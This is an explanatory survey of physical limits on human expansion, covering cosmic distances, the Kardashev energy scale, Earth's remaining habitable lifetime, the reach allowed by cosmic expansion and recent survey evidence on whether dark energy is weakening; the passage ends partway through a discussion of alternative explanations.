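# Long-run limits on human expansion: cosmic horizons, energy budgets and the prospects for settling other planets and galaxies

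## The distances, energies and timescales involved

Long-run limits on human expansion are the bounds on how far people or their descendants could spread beyond Earth, how long they could last there, and how many of them could ever live. Astronomers and physicists began to write about these bounds around 1960, mostly to learn what traces of other civilisations a telescope might pick up. Philosophers, who came to the subject later, use the same few numbers to ask how large humanity's own future could be.

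### Places

A light year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Nothing travels faster than light, so a person or a message would need at least a year, by clocks on Earth, to cover each light year.

| Place | Distance | Time for light to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, from side to side | 12,700 km | 0.04 seconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
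| Earth to the Sun | 150 million km | 8.3 minutes |
| Sun to Neptune, the outermost planet | 4.5 billion km | about 4 hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years |
| The Milky Way, from side to side | about 100,000 light years | about 100,000 years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years |
| Virgo, the nearest large cluster of galaxies | about 50 million light years | about 50 million years |
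| Edge of the affectable universe | 16.5 billion light years | light draws ever nearer and never arrives |

The steps in distance from planets to stars to galaxies are very uneven. Proxima Centauri is nearly 9,000 times as far away as Neptune, whereas Andromeda is only about 25 Milky Way widths away. Andromeda and the Milky Way are the two largest galaxies in the Local Group, a set of about 55 galaxies that gravity holds together.

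Distances to galaxies beyond the Local Group are growing, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast, like marks on a stretching rubber band. Cosmologists describe this as the stretching of the space between galaxies. The scale factor measures the stretching by giving the size of cosmic distances at a given time relative to today. It is 1 today and was close to 0 at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. The philosopher Toby Ord adopts this description in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), an accessible account of what the expansion means for travel.

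If a galaxy is now 1 billion light years away, it will be 2 billion light years away when the scale factor reaches 2. Cosmologists call this ordinary distance the proper distance. Dividing it by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which is still 1 billion light years. Comoving distance leaves out the expansion of space, so we can treat the galaxies as a nearly fixed grid and ask which points a traveller could reach.

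Cosmic expansion does not pull apart objects that a force holds together. Ord compares such objects to two weights joined by a spring on a rubber sheet. When the sheet stretches, the spring keeps the weights the same distance apart. Planets, galaxies and the Local Group keep their size in this way, while everything outside the Local Group moves away from it.

Dark energy is the name for whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. The expansion slowed for roughly the first 7.5 billion years and has accelerated since. In the standard cosmological model (ΛCDM), dark energy has a constant density of about 7 × 10⁻³⁰ grams per cubic centimetre. Matter thins out as space expands, so dark energy comes to dominate, and distances between unbound galaxies eventually double every 12 billion years. Light sent towards those galaxies covers less and less comoving distance each year. The affectable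 universe, the region that something leaving here now at light speed could ever reach, therefore has an edge, and some 150 billion years from now nothing will be able to get from the Local Group to any galaxy outside it.

### Power

What a civilisation can do at any of these distances depends on how much power it has. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses 633 exajoules a year as its baseline for present human use. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, so this is about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The fuels listed beside that total add up to only 450 exajoules, but the total is about right. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives world supply in 2025 as a little over 600 exajoules, 1.7 percent more than in 2024.

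The next larger energy source is the sunlight that reaches Earth. A planet of radius *r* orbiting at distance *R* intercepts a fraction *r*²/4*R*² of its star's light, a formula that *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) uses. For Earth, the fraction is about one part in 2.2 billion, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which Ord rounds to 2 × 10¹⁷. This is between eight and nine thousand times what people use now. The Sun puts out 4 × 10²⁶ watts in total, and the Milky Way 4 × 10³⁷, as much as a hundred billion Suns.

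The Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use, is based on these figures. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, while estimating how strong a radio signal another civilisation could send. Later accounts have distorted his wording, and *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) returns to the original definitions. A Type I civilisation has roughly the technology that people on Earth had when Kardashev was writing, and uses 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II harnesses the energy of its own star, for example with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting collectors that captures much of the star's light. Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy.

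Kardashev's Type I described a civilisation like humanity in 1964. Most later writers use the term for a civilisation that uses as much power as its planet receives from its star. The earliest example of this usage that *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) cites is from 1994. The common remark that humanity has not yet reached Type I is correct only under the newer definition.

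The astronomer Carl Sagan added decimals. He put Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and let each further tenth stand for ten times more power, which Gurses writes as

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

with P in watts. Present human use gives K = 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, disagreements over the input hardly matter (replacing 600 exajoules with 633 moves K by about 0.002), but for the same reason the numbers flatter us. The step from 0.73 to 1 looks small and means about 500 times more power. All life on Earth rates 0.89, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), so living things still handle tens of times as much power as the human economy.

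Ord adds a level to each end of the Kardashev scale. His top level, which he calls "ultimate", is the affectable universe, with a power of 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Several people have proposed a fourth type for "the universe", but Ord objects that no one could settle all of it, or even all of the observable part. His level 0 is Mesopotamia at the time of the first writing, at about 10⁸ watts.

| Source of power | Watts | K by Sagan's decimals | Ord's level |
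|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamia at the dawn of writing | about 10⁸ | 0.2 | K0, initial |
| Present human use | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | between K0 and K1 |
| Sunlight striking Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.13 | K1, planetary |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | K2, stellar |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 | K3, galactic |
| Affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 4.06 | K4, ultimate |

Ord interpolates between his own levels and rates humanity at 0.55, based on power use of 12 trillion watts. Current figures are well above that, and his method would give 0.57 for 20 trillion watts. A decimal rating on the Kardashev scale therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the scale was used.

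*Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) describes the scale as a practical guide for people searching the sky, not a deep insight into how civilisations develop. The scale does not imply that a civilisation must move from one type to the next, but it is useful here as a measure of energy use. The gaps between its levels are real, because matter is concentrated in planets, star systems and galaxies with mostly empty space between them, and Ord argues that improving one's use of a given level is usually much easier than moving up to the next.

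A civilisation that intends to last has to consider its total store of energy as well as its power, the rate at which it uses energy. Only part of any store, called free energy, can still do work. A tank of hot water in a cold room can drive a small engine until the water cools to room temperature. The heat still exists after that, spread through the air and the walls, but it can no longer drive the engine. A large amount of matter doesn't guarantee a large amount of free energy either. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, and whether anyone could extract much of the remaining energy is an open question.

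### How long Earth lasts

The first deadline comes from the Sun. It brightens as it ages because fusion makes its core denser, and a denser core burns faster. It will be about 9 percent brighter in a billion years and 20 percent brighter in two billion. The extra heat will make Earth's surface uninhabitable long before the Sun swells into a red giant, some 5 billion years from now.

How and when plants die out as the Sun brightens depends on how much warmth speeds up the reaction between carbon dioxide and silicate rocks. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, reacts with the rocks and ends up as carbonate on the sea floor, and volcanoes eventually return it to the air. If warmth speeds up the reaction a great deal, carbon dioxide levels will fall, keeping the temperature steady but starving the plants. If warmth has little effect, carbon dioxide stays in the air and the plants overheat.

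A 1992 estimate that most plants would starve in 0.9 billion years is the source of the often-quoted figure of a billion years. Recent estimates are longer. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that weathering responds only weakly to temperature, and puts the end of land plants between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years from now. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model, treating a strong and a weak response as the extremes. With a strong response, plants starve after 1.35 billion years, or 1.84 billion if some can live on a tenth of the carbon dioxide usually thought necessary. With a weak response, it becomes too hot for most land plants after 1.68 billion years and for all of them after 1.87 billion.

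The second decimal in these dates deserves little weight, because the simulations represent a climate in equilibrium and don't include a working carbon cycle. Haqq-Misra and Wolf still give a good reason to distrust the older dates: the simpler models behind them have a common origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The loss of the oceans could also limit how long plants survive. In published models, it begins between 1.1 and 2.2 billion years from now, and the low end of that range would cut the plants' time short. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) still finds that life on land will probably last at least another billion years. A reasonable estimate for plants is one to two billion years. Earth might become unpleasant for people sooner, since the global average temperature rises from 15 °C today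 to 28 °C within a billion years in the simulations with unchanged carbon dioxide.

All of this assumes that nobody intervenes. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention building sunshades, moving Earth to a wider orbit, and removing mass from the Sun so that it burns more slowly, none of which would break a law of physics.

### Three meanings of "limit"

The brightening Sun shows that the word "limit" can have more than one meaning. Some limits come from physics. No ship can travel faster than light, and solar panels on the ground cannot collect more sunlight than Earth intercepts. Even these limits hold only under stated conditions. The limit on sunlight, for example, applies only to a civilisation that stays on its planet, because collectors in orbit can capture light that would otherwise miss Earth.

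Other limits depend on how much energy or money people can spend. Physics allows a spacecraft to travel at any speed below that of light, but the energy required rises steeply as it approaches that speed. Alongside physical limits on energy use, Nachtrieb and Smith describe an economic one, in which scarce electricity becomes expensive and discourages people from building things that need it. Limits of this kind can shift by large factors as technology changes. They include the date when the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, which anyone able to pay for a sunshade could postpone.

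Other projects are possible and within a civilisation's resources, but nobody would choose to do them. Ord imagines a civilisation that sets out to bring life to a barren universe, finds simple life everywhere, and turns to exploration and stewardship instead. Such a choice could stop expansion well short of any physical limit, at a point we cannot determine by observation or calculation. Calculations of what physics permits therefore give an upper limit on expansion and should not be read as a forecast.

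The evidence about these limits varies widely in quality. Cosmological calculations are precise if the standard model of cosmology is correct, which observations of dark energy test. Thermodynamic limits rest on some of the best-confirmed laws in science, but they are better for ruling things out than for showing that a machine could come close to them. Extrapolations of energy use assume that a growth rate will persist for centuries. Engineering estimates apply sound physics to spacecraft and habitats that nobody has built, while tests of living in space are direct but cover few people and short periods. Simulations of settlement depend heavily on assumptions about motives and speeds, and a failure to find other civilisations has several possible explanations. Estimates of the number of future lives multiply many of these inputs, so they can be no more reliable than the least reliable input.

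## How far cosmic expansion lets anyone travel

Light passes everything in its immediate neighbourhood at the same speed, c, or one light year per year. As space stretches, each of those light years spans a smaller part of the grid of galaxies. When the scale factor is *a*, light crosses the grid at c/*a*: one comoving light year per year today, half of one when distances have doubled, and a tenth of one when they have grown tenfold. To find how far a signal sent now could ever get, we add up these shrinking steps over the whole of future time:

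greatest comoving distance = ∫ (c / a) dt, from today to infinity

The sum is finite because *a* eventually grows exponentially in the standard cosmological model. If *a* grew slowly enough, the sum would increase without limit. Suppose distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on. Light would cover 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion and a quarter as much in the 12 billion after that. It would never get past 17.3 billion light years, however long it travelled. The first doubling will actually take only about 11 billion years, which makes the total a little smaller, and Ord's figure is 16.5 billion light years.

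If space is flat, as observations indicate, the future of the scale factor depends on the present rate of expansion and how the contents of the universe divide between matter and dark energy. In *Cosmological horizons*, Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025) take both values from the Planck satellite, which mapped the radiation left over from the Big Bang. With 31 percent matter and 69 percent dark energy, they calculate that the limit on travel is 16.59 billion light years, give or take 0.18 billion. This margin of error applies only if the model is right.

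The same sum, taken between other starting and finishing times, gives the other distances that people often confuse with this one.

| Journey | Greatest comoving distance (billion light years) |
|---|---|
| Light that left here at the Big Bang and travels for ever | 62.9 |
| Light that left at the Big Bang and reaches us today (the edge of the observable universe) | 46.4 |
| Light that leaves here today and travels for ever (the edge of the affectable universe) | 16.5 |
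| A trip out and back at light speed, starting today | 8.2 |

The second and third distances add up to the first. Light that set out at the Big Bang and passes Earth today has covered 46.4 of the 62.9 billion light years it can ever travel, or about three quarters, and has 16.5 billion left. By this measure, we live late in the history of the universe. Ord estimates that the observable universe contains 400 billion galaxies and the affectable universe 20 billion, so we can see about twenty times as many galaxies as we could ever influence. A traveller who wants to return home must split the 16.5 billion light years between the outward and return trips, which leaves about 2 billion galaxies in range.

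In the late 1990s, two teams observing distant supernovae found that the expansion was accelerating. In *Future and Origin of our Universe* (1999), the cosmologist Starobinsky pointed out that "the coordinate volume of space which our civilization may affect is finite". He put its border at a redshift of 1.8, which means that expansion has lengthened the wavelength of the light we receive from galaxies there by 180%. He noted that astronomers could already see many galaxies beyond this border. Their light left them billions of years ago, and nothing we send now will reach them.

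Most cosmologists define the border the other way round, as the greatest distance from which light emitted today could ever reach Earth, and call it the event horizon. The two definitions always give the same distance. Ord thinks the usual definition has led people to overlook the border's importance, because it describes what an astronomer could see by waiting and leaves out what a civilisation could do.

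### Galaxies that recede faster than light

A galaxy's recession speed is its distance multiplied by the Hubble parameter, H, the rate of expansion per unit of distance. At 14.4 billion light years, the recession speed equals the speed of light. Galaxies beyond that distance can still be seen, and some can be reached. The affectable universe extends 2 billion light years further, and about a third of its volume is now receding faster than light. Davis and Lineweaver's *Expanding Confusion* (2003) collects examples, from textbooks, popular science and the professional literature, of the mistaken claim that nothing receding faster than light can be seen or reached.

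Relativity allows distant galaxies to recede faster than light. It limits how fast one object can pass another in the same place, and no galaxy overtakes a beam of light. The stretching of space carries a distant galaxy away, but the galaxy is almost at rest relative to its neighbours.

A signal sent to such a galaxy loses ground at first, because expansion adds more than a light year per year to the distance still to cover. But H falls with time, even while the expansion accelerates. Davis (2025) explains in *The Expanding Universe* that H is the scale factor's growth rate divided by the scale factor itself, and the scale factor increases proportionally faster than its growth rate. As H falls, the distance from the galaxy at which recession matches the speed of light grows from 14.4 billion light years now towards 17.3 billion in the far future. If that boundary overtakes the signal, the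 signal starts to gain on the galaxy and eventually arrives. Astronomers routinely observe light that reached us this way from galaxies that have always receded faster than light.

### Travel below the speed of light

A craft that travels at a constant fraction *f* of light speed, relative to the galaxies it passes, covers *f* times the comoving distance that light does in the same time. Its maximum range is therefore *f* times 16.5 billion light years. Volume increases with the cube of distance, so the number of galaxies within reach is proportional to *f*³.

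| Steady speed | Greatest reach (billion light years) | Share of the affectable universe | Galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.65 | 0.1% | 20 million |
| 50% | 8.25 | 12.5% | 2.5 billion |
| 90% | 14.9 | 73% | 15 billion |
| 100% | 16.5 | 100% | 20 billion |

Even in empty space, a craft needs thrust to keep a steady speed relative to the galaxies around it. If it coasts, it passes each new galaxy more slowly than the last, because the galaxies ahead are receding from its starting point. Its momentum relative to the galaxies around it falls in proportion to 1/*a*, where *a* is the scale factor that tracks the growth of cosmic distances (Heyl, *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, 2005). By the time those distances have doubled, a craft launched at 50 percent of light speed will have slowed to 28 percent, and one launched at 90 percent to 72 percent.

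At low speeds momentum is proportional to speed, so a coasting craft slows as 1/*a* while the grid of galaxies stretches by *a*. Its progress across the grid therefore falls as 1/*a*². Loeb (2022), in *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity*, adds up this progress over all future time and finds that a craft launched at 1 percent of light speed travels about 85 million light years, and one launched at 10 percent about 850 million. Both distances are roughly half what the craft would cover at a steady speed. A craft launched at 1 percent of light speed would be a hundred times faster than the chemical rockets launched so far, but it would coast only some way past the Virgo cluster.

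A civilisation could avoid most of this loss by travelling in stages, with each settled galaxy launching new craft at full speed towards its neighbours. Galaxies are typically only millions of light years apart, and space stretches very little during a trip of that length. Olson, a physicist who studies expanding civilisations, cites his own earlier simulations, in which the front of such an expansion moves at a nearly constant speed across the grid. Slowing down can also be useful, because a craft must stop at its destination and would need less fuel to do so if cosmic expansion had already slowed it. Ord points out that saving fuel this way could reduce the reachable distance by up to half.

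None of these distances depends on how long a traveller lives, because clocks on a fast ship run slowly compared with clocks in the galaxies it passes. Heyl imagines a rocket accelerating for decades at 1 g, the acceleration of gravity on Earth. It could go almost as far as a return trip allows and be back in about a century of ship time, although between 36 and 72 billion years would have passed in the Milky Way. Kwan, Lewis and James (2009), in *The Adventures of the Rocketeer*, find that a rocket accelerating continuously and never braking would cover 99 percent of its maximum distance in about 27 years of ship time.

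These calculations treat the rocket as a point with unlimited fuel, so they cover the limits set by cosmology but not those set by engines. They also show how hard navigation would be at such speeds. If Heyl's traveller began braking one second late, the ship would stop roughly 450 light years from its target. Kwan and colleagues find that a traveller who speeds up and slows down by the same amounts on both legs doesn't arrive back home, because the expansion changes between them. When dark energy dominates, the ship falls short. To correct for this, the traveller would need to know the future expansion very precisely, and small errors in the measured cosmological parameters produce large errors in position.

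### The cost of delay

The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year each year. Its volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by roughly one part in 5 billion a year. About three galaxies become permanently unreachable each year, but as a share of the total, the loss builds up slowly.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies left, out of 20 billion |
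|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 19.996 billion |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 19.96 billion |
| 100 million years | 2% | 19.6 billion |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | all but the Local Group | about 55 |

These percentages, from Ord, are almost the same for any steady speed above 2 percent of light speed, because delay reduces the reach of slow and fast craft by the same proportion. A delay of a million years would therefore be worthwhile if it made the craft even slightly faster or more likely to survive.

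Most journeys to reachable galaxies would end while the universe still looks much as it does now. Travellers who left today at light speed would reach half of these galaxies within 30 billion years, 90 percent within 60 billion and 99 percent within 100 billion. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so nearly every galaxy would still have starlight when travellers arrived.

### The isolation of the Local Group

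Gravity decides which galaxies will stay in reach for ever. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, derive a simple test of whether a large mass can hold on to something that is now moving away with the general expansion:

M > 3 × 10¹² r³

Here M is the mass in Suns and r is the present distance in megaparsecs (one megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). The nearest large cluster, Virgo, is about 16 megaparsecs away, so it would need a mass of about 10¹⁶ Suns to keep the Milky Way gravitationally bound to it. Its estimated mass is at most 10¹⁴ Suns, about a hundredth of that.

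The Milky Way is falling towards Virgo relative to the general expansion, so it once seemed possible that the two would eventually merge. Nagamine and Loeb tested this with a computer simulation in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* (2003). They started with a distribution of matter that matched the galaxies observed around us and simulated the effects of gravity and cosmic expansion until 84 billion years from now, when distances will be 166 times as large. On a comoving grid, which expands with the universe, the Local Group moved about 23 million light years towards Virgo and then stopped. Most of this movement took place in the first 30 billion years. After it stopped, the large-scale pattern of galaxies stayed the same while the distances grew. In this simulation, Virgo passes out of reach about 88 billion years from now.

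Each particle in the simulation had about the mass of a large galaxy, so it could not show what happens inside the Local Group. Nagamine and Loeb instead used the group's density to argue that it will stay together. A region must now have nearly 19 times the universe's average density to hold together against dark energy, and the Local Group is well above that threshold. They expect Andromeda and the Milky Way to merge. The positions of their simulated clusters were off by several million light years, which could shift the dates slightly but is far too little to make Virgo gravitationally bound to the Local Group.

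Published dates for complete isolation range from 100 to 175 billion years after the Big Bang. Nagamine and Loeb give the low figure as a round number for when the merged galaxy will be the only massive one left within the horizon. Busha and colleagues give the high figure, but they use a horizon of 12,600 megaparsecs, about two and a half times the distance in other calculations. With the usual horizon, their method would give about 160 billion years. Ord calculates around 150 billion. At that age, distances in the universe will be about 2,750 times as large as today, and light leaving then could cross only another 6.3 million light years, measured at today's scale. The nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group is about 6 million light years away. The remaining disagreement is small for a date so far off and doesn't affect which galaxies stay together.

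Ord uses this date to divide the future into an era of connection and an era of isolation. During the era of connection, a civilisation could still reach billions of galaxies, and its settlements could exchange messages with those in nearby groups. Conflicts and disasters could also spread between them. In the era of isolation, a civilisation could use only the matter in its own bound group or cluster, and nothing that happened in one could affect another. For a civilisation based here, the number of galaxies within reach would fall from 20 billion to the 55 or so in the Local Group, which by then would be merging into one.

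The era of isolation is also much longer than the era of contact. Busha and colleagues estimate that the longest-lived stars last 17 trillion years, about a hundred times the age of the universe when the last groups lose contact. Expansion still limits what a single group could build in that time. A ship that drifted more than 17.3 billion light years from the group could never return, so no structure larger than that could hold together.

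### Sending word home

Settlers could lose contact with their home galaxy long before the era of isolation begins. Cosmic expansion limits how far light can still travel, and that distance shrinks during a long voyage, before the settlers arrive and can send a message. Olson (2022) calculates this effect in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*.

He treats the distance that light can still cover, Rmax, as a budget. Every stage of a mission uses up the distance that light could have travelled in the meantime. Suppose that a craft goes to a galaxy at comoving distance R, at a speed v measured as a fraction of light speed. Light would have gone 1/v times as far during the voyage, so the voyage costs R/v. A signal home costs a further R. For the signal to arrive, both must fit within the budget:

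R/v + R ≤ Rmax, which gives R ≤ v Rmax / (1 + v)

The craft themselves can eventually get as far as v Rmax. The settlements that can signal home therefore lie within a fraction 1/(1 + v) of the civilisation's final radius, and make up a share

1 / (1 + v)³

of its final volume. At 10 percent of light speed, three quarters of the volume can report back. The share drops to half at 26 percent of light speed, to 30 percent at half of light speed and to 15 percent at 90 percent. As v approaches light speed, it approaches one eighth. The people at home could still see the early history of the galaxies beyond this line, by light that left before the settlers arrived, but they could never learn that anyone had settled there.

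Faster spacecraft can reach more galaxies from which a signal can still get home. At 10 percent of light speed, the region containing these galaxies fills less than 0.1 percent of the affectable universe, compared with about 11 percent at 90 percent of light speed. But greater speed also brings within reach an even larger number of additional galaxies from which no signal can get home.

Each further message in a conversation adds another R. If home must receive the settlers' first signal and get a reply back to them, the share falls to 1/(1 + 2v)³, which is one part in 27 near light speed. Close neighbours could exchange many more messages. Olson calculates that about 2,770 successive messages could pass between the Milky Way and NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and around 70 between the Milky Way and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away.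 Within the Local Group, expansion sets no limit.

Whether this would stop a civilisation from going further depends on why it was expanding. One that wanted distant galaxies only for what they could contribute at home would gain nothing from settling beyond the line. Olson contrasts this with an expansion in which the settlers of each galaxy have their own reasons for settling the next. Such an expansion could continue as far as the craft can reach, even if the settlers' aims had changed completely.

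### What the calculation assumes

All these distances assume that the density of dark energy stays constant, which recent observations have called into question. *Beyond j=1* (2026) puts the evidence for a changing density at roughly 3 to 4 standard deviations, following survey results published in 2025.

The figure of 16.5 billion light years also comes from a sum that runs to infinite time, and Starobinsky warns that no forecast of a physical system stays reliable for that long. Light leaving now will cover about half of that distance in the next 11 or 12 billion years, and nine tenths of it within 40 billion. An unexpected speed-up in the expansion after that could take away no more than the last tenth, but if dark energy faded away, however late, light could go on crossing the grid without limit. The figure is therefore much more reliable as an estimate of what is reachable in the next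 few tens of billions of years than as a permanent ceiling.

Another assumption is that matter is spread evenly, which is true only on average over regions more than about 300 million light years in radius. Some cosmologists argue that the clumping of matter into galaxies and clusters changes the expansion as a whole. Davis reports that most cosmologists expect the effect to be small, because the universe is so dilute that gravity is weak almost everywhere. Unevenness matters more for slow craft. A craft travelling at less than about 2 percent of light speed never gets far enough for the clumps to average out, so what it can reach depends on which galaxies are near the Milky Way.

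Cosmic expansion sets a maximum distance that a craft can travel at any given speed. Which speeds are achievable, and whether a craft could still work after millions of years between galaxies, depend on probe design. Olson's formula leaves out any other civilisation that might already occupy part of the space. Expansion hardly matters for very slow craft, which are limited by the Milky Way's gravity instead. Escaping the galaxy from Earth's position takes about 0.2 percent of light speed, or 600 kilometres a second, and a civilisation that could not reach that speed would probably have to stay in its own galaxy.

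## Whether dark energy is constant, and what follows if it is not

The limit of 16.5 billion light years depends on the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Cosmologists call this ratio the equation of state and write it *w*. It determines how the density changes as the scale factor *a* grows:

density ∝ a^(−3(1 + w))

Ordinary matter has almost no pressure, so *w*, the ratio of pressure to energy density, is about 0, and its density falls eightfold when distances double. If dark energy has a *w* of −1, its density never changes, as the standard cosmological model assumes. Negative pressure is tension, like the pull of a stretched spring. In general relativity, pressure also contributes to gravity, and it counts three times, once for each dimension of space, so dark energy pushes the universe apart only if *w* is below −1/3.

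The same value, *w* = −1/3, separates a finite reach from an unlimited one. Once dark energy with a constant *w* above −1 dominates, the scale factor grows as time to the power 2/(3(1 + *w*)). If that power is greater than 1, the comoving distance light covers each year shrinks fast enough that the total stays finite. At *w* = −1/3 the power is 1, and the total grows without limit, though very slowly. The distances below assume today's expansion rate and a universe that is 31 percent matter.

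| *w*, if it stays constant | Dark energy density when distances double | Greatest reach of light leaving now (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | up 23% | 14.3 |
| −1 | unchanged | 16.5 |
| −0.9 | down 19% | 19.5 |
| −0.8 | down 34% | 23.7 |
| −0.5 | down 65% | 67 |
| −1/3 | down 75% | no limit |

If *w* is below −1, dark energy grows denser as space expands, which speeds up the expansion further. Distances become infinite in a finite time, an ending called the Big Rip. Before that, the expansion tears apart galaxy groups, then galaxies, and eventually atoms. With a constant *w* of −1.1, the Big Rip would happen about 115 billion years from now.

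Dark energy could also change in ways that no constant *w* describes. Ngo (2026), in *Principle of no paradoxical Universe*, considers a dark energy that is now weakening and could regain its strength, fade towards zero, or fall below zero. A negative density would pull space together, stop the expansion and cause a collapse known as the Big Crunch.

### What the surveys found

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies in three dimensions and uses a typical spacing between them as a ruler. Sound waves travelled through the hot gas of the early universe until it cooled, and left a slight excess of galaxy pairs about 480 million comoving light years apart. The angle the ruler spans on the sky gives the distance to the galaxies, and its length along the line of sight gives the rate of expansion when their light set out (Anchordoqui and Lüst, 2026,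 *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal*).

DESI had mapped 6 million objects after one year and 30 million after three. The three-year map, published in March 2025, constrains *w* only weakly by itself. The DESI team therefore combined it with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and with catalogues of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose apparent brightness reveals their distance. They fitted all of this with a straight line:

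w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

w₀ is the value of *w* today, and wₐ sets how fast *w* changes. A constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. The best fits had w₀ above −1 and wₐ below 0, which means dark energy is now weakening. Its density seems to have fallen by about 10 percent over the last several billion years.

Cosmologists express the strength of such a result in sigma, or standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch of at least 3 sigma about once in 370 tries, and one of at least 4.2 sigma about once in 37,000. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before announcing a discovery. Anchordoqui and Lüst list how the figures changed when astronomers recalibrated the supernovae.

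| Data combined with DESI's three-year map | As first published | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave background only | 3.1 sigma | 3.1 sigma |
| Background and Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Background and Union supernovae | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Background and Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The most often quoted result, 4.2 sigma, has therefore shrunk, but the three supernova catalogues now agree better. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Supernovae Unite* that the reanalysis improved the calibration between telescopes and replaced an approximate formula for dimming by dust with the exact one. This moved the result from the supernovae alone by less than 0.2 sigma but took about 1 sigma off the combined result. The evidence that dark energy changes comes from small disagreements between kinds of data, so a slight shift in one kind can have a large effect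 on the combined result.

Later work has left the evidence against constant dark energy near 3 sigma. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) adds a measurement from hydrogen clouds that absorb the light of distant quasars, and finds 2.7 sigma without supernova data. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) uses new maps of how matter bends the light of the microwave background, and finds less than 3 sigma with two of the three supernova catalogues.

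The Dark Energy Survey provides a partly independent check. It recorded 669 million galaxies over an eighth of the sky in 758 nights between 2013 and 2019, using a 570-megapixel camera in Chile, according to Nordita's *Dark energy survey scientists release new analysis of how the universe expands*. The survey measures the expansion with supernovae and galaxy spacing. It also measures how matter has clumped together, using the positions of galaxies and how gravity distorts the images of galaxies behind them.

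Astronomy's *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results* (January 2026) described the survey's final results as aligning most closely with the standard model, whereas Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (November 2026) reports that they "don't quite fit the leading theory". Both descriptions are fair, because the mismatch is real but weak. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combines all the survey's measurements and finds a 2.2 sigma departure from constant dark energy. Adding DESI data raises this to 2.3 sigma, and adding the microwave background as well raises it to 3.0. The survey team hid the cosmological results from themselves until they had settled the method, to avoid steering the analysis towards an expected answer.

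When the full analysis was repeated with one kind of data left out each time, the departure from constant dark energy ranged from 2.3 to 3.2 sigma and was always towards weakening dark energy. Without the supernova data it was 2.6 sigma, so an error in supernova brightness could not explain all of it.

The largest supernova catalogue so far came out in September 2026. Camilleri and colleagues merged the Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey samples and applied the same corrections to all 2,884 supernovae. The supernovae alone are consistent with a constant *w*. Combined with measurements of galaxy spacing and the cosmic microwave background, they give w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60, which departs from constant dark energy by 3.1 or 3.3 sigma, depending on the statistic.

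A Bayesian comparison of the same data gives only a weak preference for changing dark energy. The sigma figures measure how much better the line, with its two extra parameters, fits than a constant. The Bayesian comparison also penalizes a model for the range of values its extra parameters could have taken, most of which fit badly. At this level of evidence, the choice of method determines whether the result looks interesting or marginal.

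More data should help settle the question. In November 2026, the case that dark energy is changing rested on DESI's first three years of data, and the analysis of its full five-year survey was still to come. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls the results so far preliminary and says the final map will include almost 50 million galaxies.

### What else could explain the signal

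The cosmologist George Efstathiou doubts the DESI team's reading of their data. He told Schilling that the team put the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and added, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong." One of his concerns is that astronomers used different instruments to observe the nearby and distant supernovae. A small brightness offset between the two groups would look like a change in dark energy.

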